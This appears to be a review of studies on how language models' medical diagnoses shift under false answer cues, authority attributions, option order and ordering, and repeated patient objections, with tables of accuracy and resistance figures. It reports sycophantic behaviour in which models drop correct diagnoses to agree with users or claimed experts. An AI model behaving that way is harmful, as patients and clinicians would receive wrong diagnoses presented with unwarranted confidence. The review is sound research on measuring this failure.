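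When the cues were true, every model chose the right answer more than 88% of the time. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often answer cues must be right to raise accuracy overall on questions like these. A false cue lowered R1-14B's accuracy by 34 points and a true one raised it by about 41 points or more, so cues that were right 46% of the time would improve its accuracy overall. GPT-5.4 also lost 34 points to a false cue, but it scored 78% without cues, so a true one could add at most 22 points. The cues would have to be right at least 61% of the time for it to break even.

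The averages hide a large difference between sources. GPT-5.4 shifted towards the false answer by only 4 points when the prompt attributed that answer to the patient, as it did in about a third of the questions. On the rest, it shifted by about 63 points on average, so its overall average understates how strongly it follows an answer attributed to a guideline or to no one. The other two models also shifted much less when the answer was attributed to the patient.

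A sentence with no reason in it outweighs one with a reason, probably because a model can check a reason. GPT-5.4 can presumably recall how long a manic episode has to last, so it can reject the false threshold, and even if it accepts the threshold, it still has the rest of the case to use. "The correct answer is B" contains no fact to check. The model can test it only by working out the whole question, and if its own answer differs, it has to choose between them.

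This would explain why the gap is wider in stronger models, which know more medical facts. It also fits the results for true cues, where the two kinds differed by only 2 to 4 points, although all the models' near-perfect scores may have hidden a larger difference. The resemblance to an answer key mentioned earlier probably contributes too. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test these explanations directly, but they found signs in R1-14B's reasoning traces that answer cues take effect later than evidence cues.

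### Which false facts mislead models

False evidence still changes many of the models' answers, especially when it resembles a rule. Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the evidence cues, tested seven models, nearly all from early 2026, in eleven configurations, with four of the models run at two levels of reasoning effort. One false sentence cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models switched away from 51.5% of their initially correct answers, mostly to the option that the sentence supported.

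Invented exceptions, such as a contraindication that does not exist, overturned 64.1% of correct answers, and altered numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%. Striking but irrelevant details overturned only 20.9%, but this may be mainly because of who supplied them rather than because they were irrelevant. False sentences overturned 69.5% of correct answers when they came from an authority, 65.2% when they had no source and 18.5% when they came from a patient. In the questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad reused, 787 of the 952 irrelevant details came from patients.

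Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt with one sentence for every option, including a true sentence for the right answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without the sentences. The models still changed 18.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but they corrected about as many wrong answers. This is encouraging for cases where the record contains evidence on both sides, but a real record may contain only the mistaken claim.

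The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort gave up 36.1% of its correct answers in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, but only 19.3% when Linzmayer and Elhadad gave it evidence cues from the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also used two other sets of questions, but these could explain the difference only if GPT-5.4 had given up nearly 90% of its correct answers on them. The instructions are a more likely cause, because Linzmayer and Elhadad kept them identical with and without a cue, and Zhou and colleagues did not.

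A panel of clinicians reviewed 89 responses to prompts that contained a false sentence. They judged 34 (38%) to be wrong, influenced by the false sentence and capable of causing serious harm. But 75 of the 89 (84%) were wrong in some way, compared with 62% of responses in the full experiment, so the share of seriously harmful responses is probably lower in the full experiment.

### Opinions from users, doctors and patients

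Christophe and colleagues used the wording "I think the correct answer is x", which sounds more like a person giving an opinion than "The correct answer is D" does. It lowered the accuracy of six leading models on MedQA by between 0.3 and 7.5 points. When the user also claimed to be a medical expert, accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 19.8 points. The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 among the models that resist the expert and describes Kimi K2 as vulnerable, but its table gives GPT-5.2 a slightly worse adjusted sycophancy score (0.17, compared with 0.15 for Kimi K2).

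The next table compares results from three studies that used MedQA questions. The studies selected and presented the questions differently, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Model and year of release | How the prompt presents the wrong answer | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | As the usual diagnosis | 72.7% | 62.7% | Schmidgall and colleagues |
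| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | As the user's opinion | 90.0% | 89.7% | Christophe and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | As the opinion of a user who claims expertise | 90.0% | 88.4% | Christophe and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | As the correct answer, from various sources | 81.8% | 44.0% | Linzmayer and Elhadad |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | As the user's opinion | 94.3% | 92.4% | Christophe and colleagues |
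| GPT-5.2 (2025) | As the opinion of a user who claims expertise | 94.3% | 83.2% | Christophe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | As the correct answer, from various sources | 89.6% | 54.0% | Linzmayer and Elhadad |

The studies differ most on gpt-oss-120b, which lost less than 2 points of accuracy when a self-described expert gave an opinion but 38 points when the prompt asserted an answer. The model's accuracy without a suggestion also differs between the studies, so other settings may have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. "I think" signals that a statement could be wrong, whereas "the correct answer is" presents the matter as settled. A hospital that tested gpt-oss-120b only with users' opinions would conclude that it was almost immune to suggestion.

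The speaker's seniority can also matter a great deal. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed the same wrong hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. They tested three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. On questions the models had first answered correctly, accuracy fell to 15%, 29% and 34% respectively after the physician's hint. Hints from more junior speakers had less effect, and the first-year student's had almost none. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar ranking by expertise on legal and scientific questions.

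These results may partly reflect justified deference. The three models got only about 60% of the questions right on their own. A board-certified physician might well do better on a licensing exam, in which case following the physician would raise a model's overall accuracy.

Exam questions also list other possible answers. Geduk and colleagues gave no options and asked for the most likely diagnosis, so the only diagnosis named in the question was often the wrong one. In March 2026 they tested the standard versions of five chatbots in Turkish, with extra reasoning turned off. When the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a radiologist, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 28.5% for ChatGPT-5.3, 65.0% to 32.5% for Gemini 3, 58.5% to 39.5% for Grok 4, 53.5% to 33.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59.5% to 44.0% for DeepSeek V3.2. Each chatbot answered each version of a question only once, so some of the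 changes may be random. But random changes would not favour the suggested diagnosis, which the chatbots adopted in 32.5% to 54.0% of cases.

Cases with images were affected about as much as cases described only in text, but they were different cases, so this doesn't prove that a model relies on a scan as heavily as on a written description of it. A larger image test, *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), paired 2,122 medical images with multiple-choice questions and used 90 misleading prompts written in the voices of patients, medical students and physicians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the user's wrong answer 46.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 59.2% of the time. Both models date from early 2025.

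Those rates overstate the effect of the suggestions. They include cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway, and GPT-4.1 got a third of the questions wrong without any suggestion. The researchers also kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials.

Studies disagree most about how often models defer to patients. Although models largely ignored patients in other work, GPT-4.1 followed patients in EchoBench 59% of the time, on average, and physicians 55% of the time. This may be because the patients in EchoBench often cited an authority, such as a medical website or a diagnosis from a hospital in a richer region. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong answer 66% of the time when the patient cited such a hospital, but 49% when the patient cited friends or family.

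The length of the exchange may matter too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which simulated consultations where the patient held a mistaken belief throughout, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost between 7 and 9 points of accuracy and ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo lost 39. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B also adopted an invented disease after a patient's message in a conversation. An exam question in which the patient "states that the correct answer is A" is odd, and a model may dismiss that statement more readily than a patient's account of their own illness.

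Some evidence goes against the usual ranking by authority. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 written cases about treatment. People in nine different roles challenged the correct recommendation, and only 7.1% of the responses were sycophantic. Geduk and colleagues report that vulnerable users, such as a medical student, had more influence than authority figures. The low rate is less surprising because the study used only cases with a unanimous correct answer at the start, and models are probably more confident about these than about typical exam questions.

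### Difficulty, confidence and stronger models

Harder questions seem to make models easier to sway. Linzmayer and Elhadad's false answer cues raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by 40 points on MedQA and by 52 points on the much harder MedXpertQA. The other two models also shifted more on MedXpertQA. We would expect this pattern if the models' deference were justified. MedXpertQA's ten options also make a suggestion stronger evidence under the rule given earlier, since someone guessing among ten options is less likely to land on any particular one.

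In *EchoBench*, GPT-4.1 chose the user's wrong answer in 27% of neurosurgery cases and 93% of haematology cases. Models followed users more often in specialties where their own accuracy was lower. Part of this pattern would appear even if models ignored the user, because a model that makes more mistakes will choose the suggested wrong option more often.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a suggestion has misled it. When the prompt contained the radiologist's wrong diagnosis, the chatbots tested by Geduk and colleagues were right only 35.5% of the time but reported an average confidence of 76.7%. Without a suggestion, they were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. That difference disappeared when the prompt included the radiologist's opinion, so the confidence scores would not have helped a doctor decide which answers to check.

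More capable models are often, but not always, more resistant to a wrong diagnosis. Christophe and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the user stated a plain opinion ("I think"), the adjusted sycophancy score fell from 0.30 at 4 billion parameters to 0.09 at 235 billion. When the user claimed to be an expert, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.38. In the Llama 3 family, size helped only among the smallest models. The score for a plain opinion fell from 0.57 at 1 billion parameters to 0.14 at 3 billion, but was 0.21 at 8 billion and 0.22 at 70 billion. When the user claimed to be an expert, the 70-billion model scored 0.29, worse than the 8-billion model's 0.22.

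Google's models show most clearly that an accurate model can still be easily misled. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had the highest accuracy without false evidence, at 83.5%, but one false sentence reduced it to 29.9%. Gemini 3 was also the most accurate of the five chatbots on the dental cases, and its accuracy fell the most when the radiologist was wrong.

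More reasoning does not reliably help either. With higher reasoning effort, the share of correct answers that models gave up fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Christophe and colleagues report that the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 are especially vulnerable to claims of expertise, but their detailed results give those versions identical scores with and without such claims, so this finding is hard to interpret.

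Training a model on medical material does not guarantee that it will resist a wrong diagnosis, and in some cases seems to make it perform worse. LLaVA-Med V1.5, a medical version of the image model LLaVA, chose the user's wrong answer in 98.8% of *EchoBench* cases, compared with 55.4% for the general LLaVA-V1.5-7B. It was also less accurate than the general model when the prompt suggested no answer. Its rate barely varied across the nine kinds of misleading prompt, which suggests that it copied any answer it was given, whatever the user's argument. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues blame poor training data that left the model unable to follow instructions. MedDr, which had better medical data, followed the user 58.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4.1. The medical models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to a medical version of a current commercial model.

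None of these single-prompt medical experiments used a model released after April 2026, and the evidence on later models comes from conversations or non-medical subjects. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a physician disagreed with the model's diagnosis in a second message and named a wrong one. Qwen3.7-plus adopted the wrong diagnosis most often when the physician was an attending, in 10.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the invented disease that misled Gemma-3-27B. But it was a patient who named that disease, and GPT-5.4 already ignored nearly all wrong answers from patients. A plausible wrong diagnosis attributed to a clinical guideline would be a much harder test.

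## How a supplied list of options changes the answer

A list of options can change a model's answer even if nobody has said which option they prefer. The model may favour an option because it comes first, is labelled A, or also appears elsewhere in the prompt. If the right answer isn't on the list, the model may pick a wrong one instead of saying so. Each effect needs its own test, because one change to the prompt often alters two of them at once.

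### The order of the options

To test for order effects, researchers rearrange the options and change nothing else. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this with MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran every question four times, with the correct answer first in position A, then in B, C and D. A model unaffected by order would score the same each time. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores in its best and worst positions.

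| Model | Answers at once | Answers at once, after five examples | Reasons first | Reasons first, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking the model to think step by step narrowed the gap for most models, probably because they then worked out an answer before looking for its letter. But GPT-5.2's gap was the same with and without reasoning, and it grew when the prompt also contained five examples with reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to order. That holds for the smallest model, but Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when both answered without reasoning first.

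Results in English may not carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2 in Chinese. Li and colleagues also describe reasoning models as nearly immune to order effects, but their multiple-choice evidence comes only from DeepSeek models.

Early studies reported larger effects. In 2023 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options lowered models' performance by between 13% and 75%, according to *GYROval* (2026). *SCOPE* (2025) describes the same 75% as a possible gain for GPT-4. Both could be right if the figure is the gap between a good order and a bad one. The measured effect also depends on how researchers read the answer. Some let the model write a reply, while others look only at the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D as its first token. *SCOPE* cites work in which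 written replies were less sensitive to order.

A small gap in accuracy can hide a lot of changed answers. If a model drifts to the first option on some questions and to the last on others, the changes partly cancel out in the average. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) gives an exact relationship for the letters a model chooses. Suppose every option appears equally often in every position. On questions where the model sticks to one option whatever the order, it picks each letter equally often. Any overall preference for a letter must therefore come from the other questions, so

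spread in letter choices = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options, and the positional skew is the spread in letter choices on those questions alone. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 10 points would have an overall spread of only 4 points, so a reader who saw only the overall spread would miss that four in ten answers depended on the order.

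Flip rates can be much higher than that. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model gave the same answer under all five orderings on only 23.4% of questions. Order effects are harder to find in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was statistically detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60 to 95%. A model with a near-perfect exam score has few uncertain answers that reordering the options could change, but it may have many more on difficult cases.

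### Letters and category names

Moving the correct answer from A to D changes both its letter and its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this kind of test can't show which change affects the model's choice. The experiment by Li and colleagues has the same limitation, because the first option was always A. So does a result in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, where the medical model chose A on 76% of questions after seeing a few examples, although A was correct on only 32.2%.

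To separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, researchers can keep the options in place and swap their letters, so that the first option is labelled D, or remove the letters altogether. A 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters mattered more than the positions. *GYROval* also cites a study that found a preference for A in 43 models even when the options were in random order. But random order alone doesn't show that the letter is responsible, because if A always labels the first option, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for first place.

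Removing the option letters doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often, which suggests that the letters had suppressed a preference for the first position. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but *Bits or permutations?* cites similar evidence about answers. Hanna and Feng tried two ways of removing labels, and neither reliably improved accuracy.

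In coding, the labels are usually names or codes, and their wording can change what a category seems to mean. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions for labelling short texts. Some versions reversed the order of the labels, and others replaced them with synonyms, a finer scale, or stronger or weaker terms. Five open models labelled each text 100 times per version, in tasks covering offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. For the offensiveness and emotion tasks, ten people labelled a smaller set of texts under each of ten versions. These tasks often have no single right answer, so the researchers compared the distributions of answers.

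New label sets shifted the answers of both people and models, while reversing the order of the labels affected models more than people. The effect of order is better evidence of a fault in the models, because reversing the list doesn't change the text or the categories. A new set of labels can change the question, so somebody who chose "offensive" from three labels may sensibly choose "slightly offensive" from five. The study may overstate the difference between models and people, because the researchers chose some of the versions they showed to people on the basis that those versions had moved the models most. Its tasks are also more subjective than choosing a billing code with an official definition.

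### Averaging over orderings

*GYROval* reports that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove its preference. The usual remedy is to ask the same question several times with the options in different orders, match each letter to the option it stood for, and average the results. In the invented example below, two patients both have appendicitis, and a model is given the same four diagnoses in four orders.

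| Options in order A, B, C, D | Answer for patient 1 | Answer for patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, diverticulitis, kidney stone, gastroenteritis | A: appendicitis | A: appendicitis |
| Diverticulitis, kidney stone, gastroenteritis, appendicitis | A: diverticulitis | A: diverticulitis |
| Kidney stone, gastroenteritis, appendicitis, diverticulitis | C: appendicitis | A: kidney stone |
| Gastroenteritis, appendicitis, diverticulitis, kidney stone | B: appendicitis | A: gastroenteritis |

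The model got both patients right with the first order and both wrong with the second, so a test that used only one of these orders would have been misleading. Over all four orders, its accuracy is 50%. For patient 1, appendicitis gets three votes out of four, so a majority vote gives the right diagnosis and also shows that diverticulitis is a serious alternative. For patient 2, every diagnosis gets one vote because the model chose A each time, so its answers contain no information about the patient.

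The share of option orderings that produce the same answer can therefore serve as a rough measure of confidence, and *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* uses it this way. This may be more useful than asking a chatbot how sure it is, since the dental chatbots' stated confidence revealed little. Repeating one ordering several times shows how much of the disagreement is random.

The four orders in the table are a *cyclic permutation*, in which each new list moves the first option to the end. Every option appears once in every position, and a list of *k* options needs only *k* runs. Testing every order would take *k*! runs, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic permutation doesn't remove every effect of order, however. Diverticulitis directly follows appendicitis in three of the four lists, so if being next to a similar diagnosis affects the answer, averaging the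 runs won't remove that effect. *SCOPE* describes an alternative that needs less computation, called PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from 5% of the data and then corrects for it.

Averaging is unsuitable for a shortlist that a search step has ranked from best match to worst, because it would throw the ranking away.

### Options that affect the choice without anyone recommending them

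Adding an option can change the choice between the others. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two job candidates, each better at one of two equally important skills. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The researchers then added a third candidate with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, who was worse than the first in both skills.

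In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment, the presence of a third candidate whom nobody should hire made both models more likely to choose the first candidate, even though it gave no information about the other two. GPT-3.5 showed this effect for all six jobs and GPT-4 for five of them. The results were averaged over all six possible orders, so the position of the candidates can't explain the effect, and a warning about it in the prompt didn't remove it. The researchers also tried adding stronger candidates who couldn't be hired because they lacked a work permit. These had a less consistent effect but sometimes shifted the choice. A diagnosis that a doctor has already excluded is similar, since it is in the text but not available to choose. Both models are now old, and the study tested hiring rather than diagnosis, so the results are only a reason to test for the effect in medicine.

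Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested excluded diagnoses more directly. Their prompts named the correct answer and told the model that other physicians had rejected it. This is the test described earlier, so deference would move the model away from the correct answer and anchoring would move it closer.

The researchers used the MedQA test questions and a harder set called Medbullets. They varied whether the physicians in the prompt had "ruled out" the correct answer or considered that it "might not be" right, whether those physicians were experts or novices, and whether the prompt called the model a medical expert or a medical assistant. They tested five commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash) and three open models with 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3, a medical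 version of it called Med42, and a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model built on LLaMA-3).

The commercial models were more accurate to begin with but lost more accuracy when the prompt contained the physicians' opinion. GPT-4o was the most affected, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the larger Claude and Gemini models were more affected than the smaller ones. Firmly worded opinions reduced accuracy the most, and expert physicians' opinions misled the models more than novices' did. Calling a commercial model an expert reduced the effect somewhat. The open models changed little, and in some conditions LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate.

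Each prompt ended by telling the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly", so a model that followed its instructions had to get the question wrong. Some of the commercial models' losses may reflect obedience to that instruction rather than deference to physicians. The preprint's supplement also swaps the labels for the firm and hedged prompts. This is probably a slip, but if the analysis contained the same mistake, the finding about tone would be reversed.

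In a second experiment, Lim and colleagues removed information instead of adding it. On MedQA, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the test results, and least without details such as age and sex. On Medbullets, the patient's history mattered most. The commercial models again lost more accuracy than the open ones. They may make more use of the information in the prompt, which helps when it is good and hurts when it is missing or false.

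The preprint attributes the open models' gains to inconsistent reasoning and confusion. It suggests that these models had less training on human preferences, so they followed users less closely and sometimes reached the right answer by chance. Lim and colleagues published a later version in the *Journal of Healthcare Informatics Research* in December 2025, which keeps the main conclusions about tone and authority. A trade-press summary of that version explains the gains differently. It reports that the models favored whichever option the prompt mentioned, regardless of what the prompt said about it, and that the gains disappeared when the researchers changed the prompts to remove this bias.

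Anchoring explains the gains better than confusion does. Confusion makes answers more random, which could produce an occasional lucky answer but lowers the overall score of any model that was doing better than guessing. A pull towards the named option could raise accuracy, because in this experiment the named option was always correct. The result with the changed prompts also supports anchoring, but the strength of the pull is unknown because the published abstract doesn't mention the gains and the summary gives no figures.

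The preprint's example is weak evidence of confusion. A man with schizophrenia has a milky discharge from both nipples, and the model must choose which of several drugs is *not* a likely cause. The correct answer is bromocriptine, which, according to the prompt, expert physicians have ruled out. LLaMA-3 answered bromocriptine, then wrote that the physicians had excluded it and another option was needed. The explanation contradicts the answer, but the prompt required the answer first, so LLaMA-3 had already chosen when it wrote the explanation. The wording is also ambiguous. If the physicians had ruled out bromocriptine as a *cause*, they were right, and their opinion supported the correct answer.

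If anchoring raised the open models' scores, it may also have affected the commercial ones. Anchoring to the named answer would then have offset part of the loss from deferring to the physicians, so the loss from deference alone would be larger than the measured loss. A later study, *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, kept the novice and expert physicians but had them recommend a wrong option. That is closer to the usual clinical danger, but it can't separate deference from anchoring, because both push the model towards the same wrong answer.

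### Lists without the right answer

Researchers test what a model does when the right answer is missing by replacing the correct option with a phrase such as "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports one such test by Bedi and colleagues, who used 68 medical questions. The last column gives each fall in accuracy as a number of questions.

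| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Questions lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 38.2 | 26 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. They are probably the better guide to current systems, although all six models date from early 2025 or before. The difference between the two is five answers out of 68, which is too small to rank them.

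The falls in accuracy show that these models often chose a wrong answer from the list, but they don't explain why. The original question only requires a model to recognise the correct diagnosis, while the altered version requires it to reject every diagnosis listed, which is harder for people too. "None of the other answers" is also seldom correct in real exams, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Asking for the diagnosis before showing any options would help to separate these explanations. If a model names the right disease and then picks a different one from the list, the list has misled it. If it can't name the disease, its original correct answer depended on seeing the option.

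*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* alters only questions that the model has already answered correctly, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for a failure. But the test also tells the model that more than one option may be right, which makes it harder to tell how much of a failure comes from the missing answer.

A real shortlist may omit both the right answer and a "none of these" option, in which case the model can be right only by going outside the list. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, a test on 200 German medical exam questions, all three chatbots occasionally answered outside the list. The study treats such answers as a safety concern, which is reasonable in an exam where the right answer is always listed. The same behaviour would be useful to a coder whose shortlist lacks the right code, but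 a system that forces the model to return a listed code prevents it.

### From multiple-choice scores to open diagnosis

The three chatbots in the German test scored between 93% and 96% on questions that medical students answered correctly about 35% of the time. These scores are strong evidence of medical knowledge because guessing explains little of them. A model that knows the answer to a share *q* of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random will score *q* + (1 − *q*)/4, so a score of 90% corresponds to knowing about 87% of the answers. Guessing matters more at lower scores, and a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47%.

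A list also helps by removing wrong answers that the model might otherwise choose, an effect this formula ignores. Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Without a list, a model gives pericarditis a probability of 30%, pulmonary embolism 25%, pneumonia 10%, and asthma and heart failure 5% each, with the remaining 25% spread over many other diseases. It wrongly answers pericarditis. If an examiner offers only pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, asthma and heart failure, pulmonary embolism has 25 of the remaining 45 points, or 56%, and the model answers correctly. The only new information it has received is that the answer is one of these four.

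Exam questions also tend to supply all the relevant findings at once, whereas a doctor starts with a complaint and must decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Rao and colleagues that took 21 models through 29 standard cases. The models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but did badly early on, when several diagnoses were still possible. Marc Succi, a Harvard radiologist who worked on the study, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks focus on final answers or exam-style questions, while real care proceeds step by step as the information changes.

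A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model can usually pick the right diagnosis for a complete case from a short list that includes it. It doesn't show how often the model would produce that diagnosis without a list, or whether it would flag the omission if the list left it out. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a doctor's differential needs a model that can do both, because some of the cases where a second opinion matters most are those where the doctor's list is missing the disease.

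## How answers shift over a conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a single prompt, the user can repeat an objection and press harder each time. The model's first answer also stays in the text it processes, so it can influence later answers. If the model asks the questions, as a doctor would, an early guess also affects which questions it asks and therefore what information it gets.

Repeating an objection should barely change a model's answer. When a patient says "I don't think that's right", that is weak evidence against the model's diagnosis. But a patient who has objected once will probably object again whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the second objection adds almost no evidence. A model that weighed evidence well would lower its confidence slightly after the first objection and then keep it there until the patient mentioned a new symptom or test result.

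### Four objections in a row

Kim and colleagues measured how long ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their first answer under growing pressure. The models had to name a diagnosis for each of 897 case reports and answer yes, no or maybe to 1,000 questions about research abstracts from a dataset called PubMedQA. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the ten, wrote four objections to each answer, in this order: mild confusion, a restatement of the user's view or a related misconception, a personal anecdote, and doubt about whether an AI could be trusted. After each reply, o4-mini judged whether the model had abandoned its first answer.

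The study's main measure, Resistance, is calculated after each objection *t*:

R(*t*) = cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer ÷ all cases.

A simple flip count gives only the share of answers that changed by the end, 1 − R(4). An older measure, the mean turn of flip, averages the number of the objection that first changed each answer, counting answers that never changed as 5. It equals 1 + R(1) + R(2) + R(3) + R(4), so quite different patterns can produce the same figure.

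| Model and task | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(4) | Mean turn of flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 98.9% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 4.86 |
| o3-mini, diagnosis | 98.3% | 97.3% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 4.68 |
| GPT-5, diagnosis | 93.0% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 83.3% | 4.55 |
| GPT-4o, diagnosis | 73.6% | 57.5% | 46.3% | 38.6% | 3.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, diagnosis | 44.1% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 2.05 |
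| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PubMedQA | 53.4% | 28.7% | 23.8% | 15.5% | 2.21 |
| o4-mini, PubMedQA | 63.9% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 2.21 |

On PubMedQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini flipped their answers at the same turn on average and kept almost the same share of answers to the end. But Sonnet 4.5 lost 47 points at the first expression of confusion, while o4-mini's largest loss, 39 points, came at the second objection. Sonnet 4.5's weakness would probably affect more conversations, since many users ask for clarification and fewer go on to argue.

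The resistance measure counts an answer as lost from the first change, even if the model later returns to it. The objections always came in the same order, so o3-mini's drop at the third could be due to the anecdote itself or to the build-up of pressure. The Claude results need some caution because the researchers capped Claude's replies at 300 tokens and left its extended thinking off. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as the judge on a sample of 500 cases, it found fewer lost answers for every model, but the order of the three companies stayed the same.

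Most of the models changed their answers far more often on PubMedQA than on diagnosis. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of answers makes models easier to sway, which would be a problem for coding. But the scoring may explain part of the difference. On PubMedQA, moving from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, whereas a diagnosis counted as changed only if the new reply contradicted the old one.

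The OpenAI models were also 1.8 to 5.1 times as likely to keep a wrong PubMedQA answer as a right one through all four objections. GPT-5, for example, gave up 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are more confident when defending wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that these models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. "Maybe" is hard to argue against and is rarely the answer marked correct, so many of the wrong answers may have been unusually easy to keep.

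### Disagreement without a diagnosis

Kim and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the conversation continued without an objection, but Manoranjan and colleagues did. In some of their conversations, the simulated patient asked a neutral follow-up question; in others, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a diagnosis; and in the rest, the patient insisted on a particular belief. The nine models updated their ranked diagnoses after each of three such messages.

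When patients expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more often than it did for most patients who named one. This may be because the model has no specific diagnosis to check against the symptoms and reject when a patient says only "I'm not sure about that."

When patients named a wrong diagnosis, models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. A test that recorded only adoption would miss nearly half of these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, adopted an invented disease in 2.8% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0%. Some of that is ordinary instability, since a neutral question from the patient was enough to make Luna drop 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently. For seven of the other eight models, that figure was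 at most 11.4%. When the patient expressed mild doubt, the share of these diagnoses that models dropped ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, to 93.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Every model became less accurate on the MedQA cases over the conversation, although changing a diagnosis can sometimes correct a mistake. When the patient believed in a plausible wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 points, and by about 12 points for both Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Most changes in diagnosis came after the first of the three objections, so these models overreacted to the objection itself more than to its repetition.

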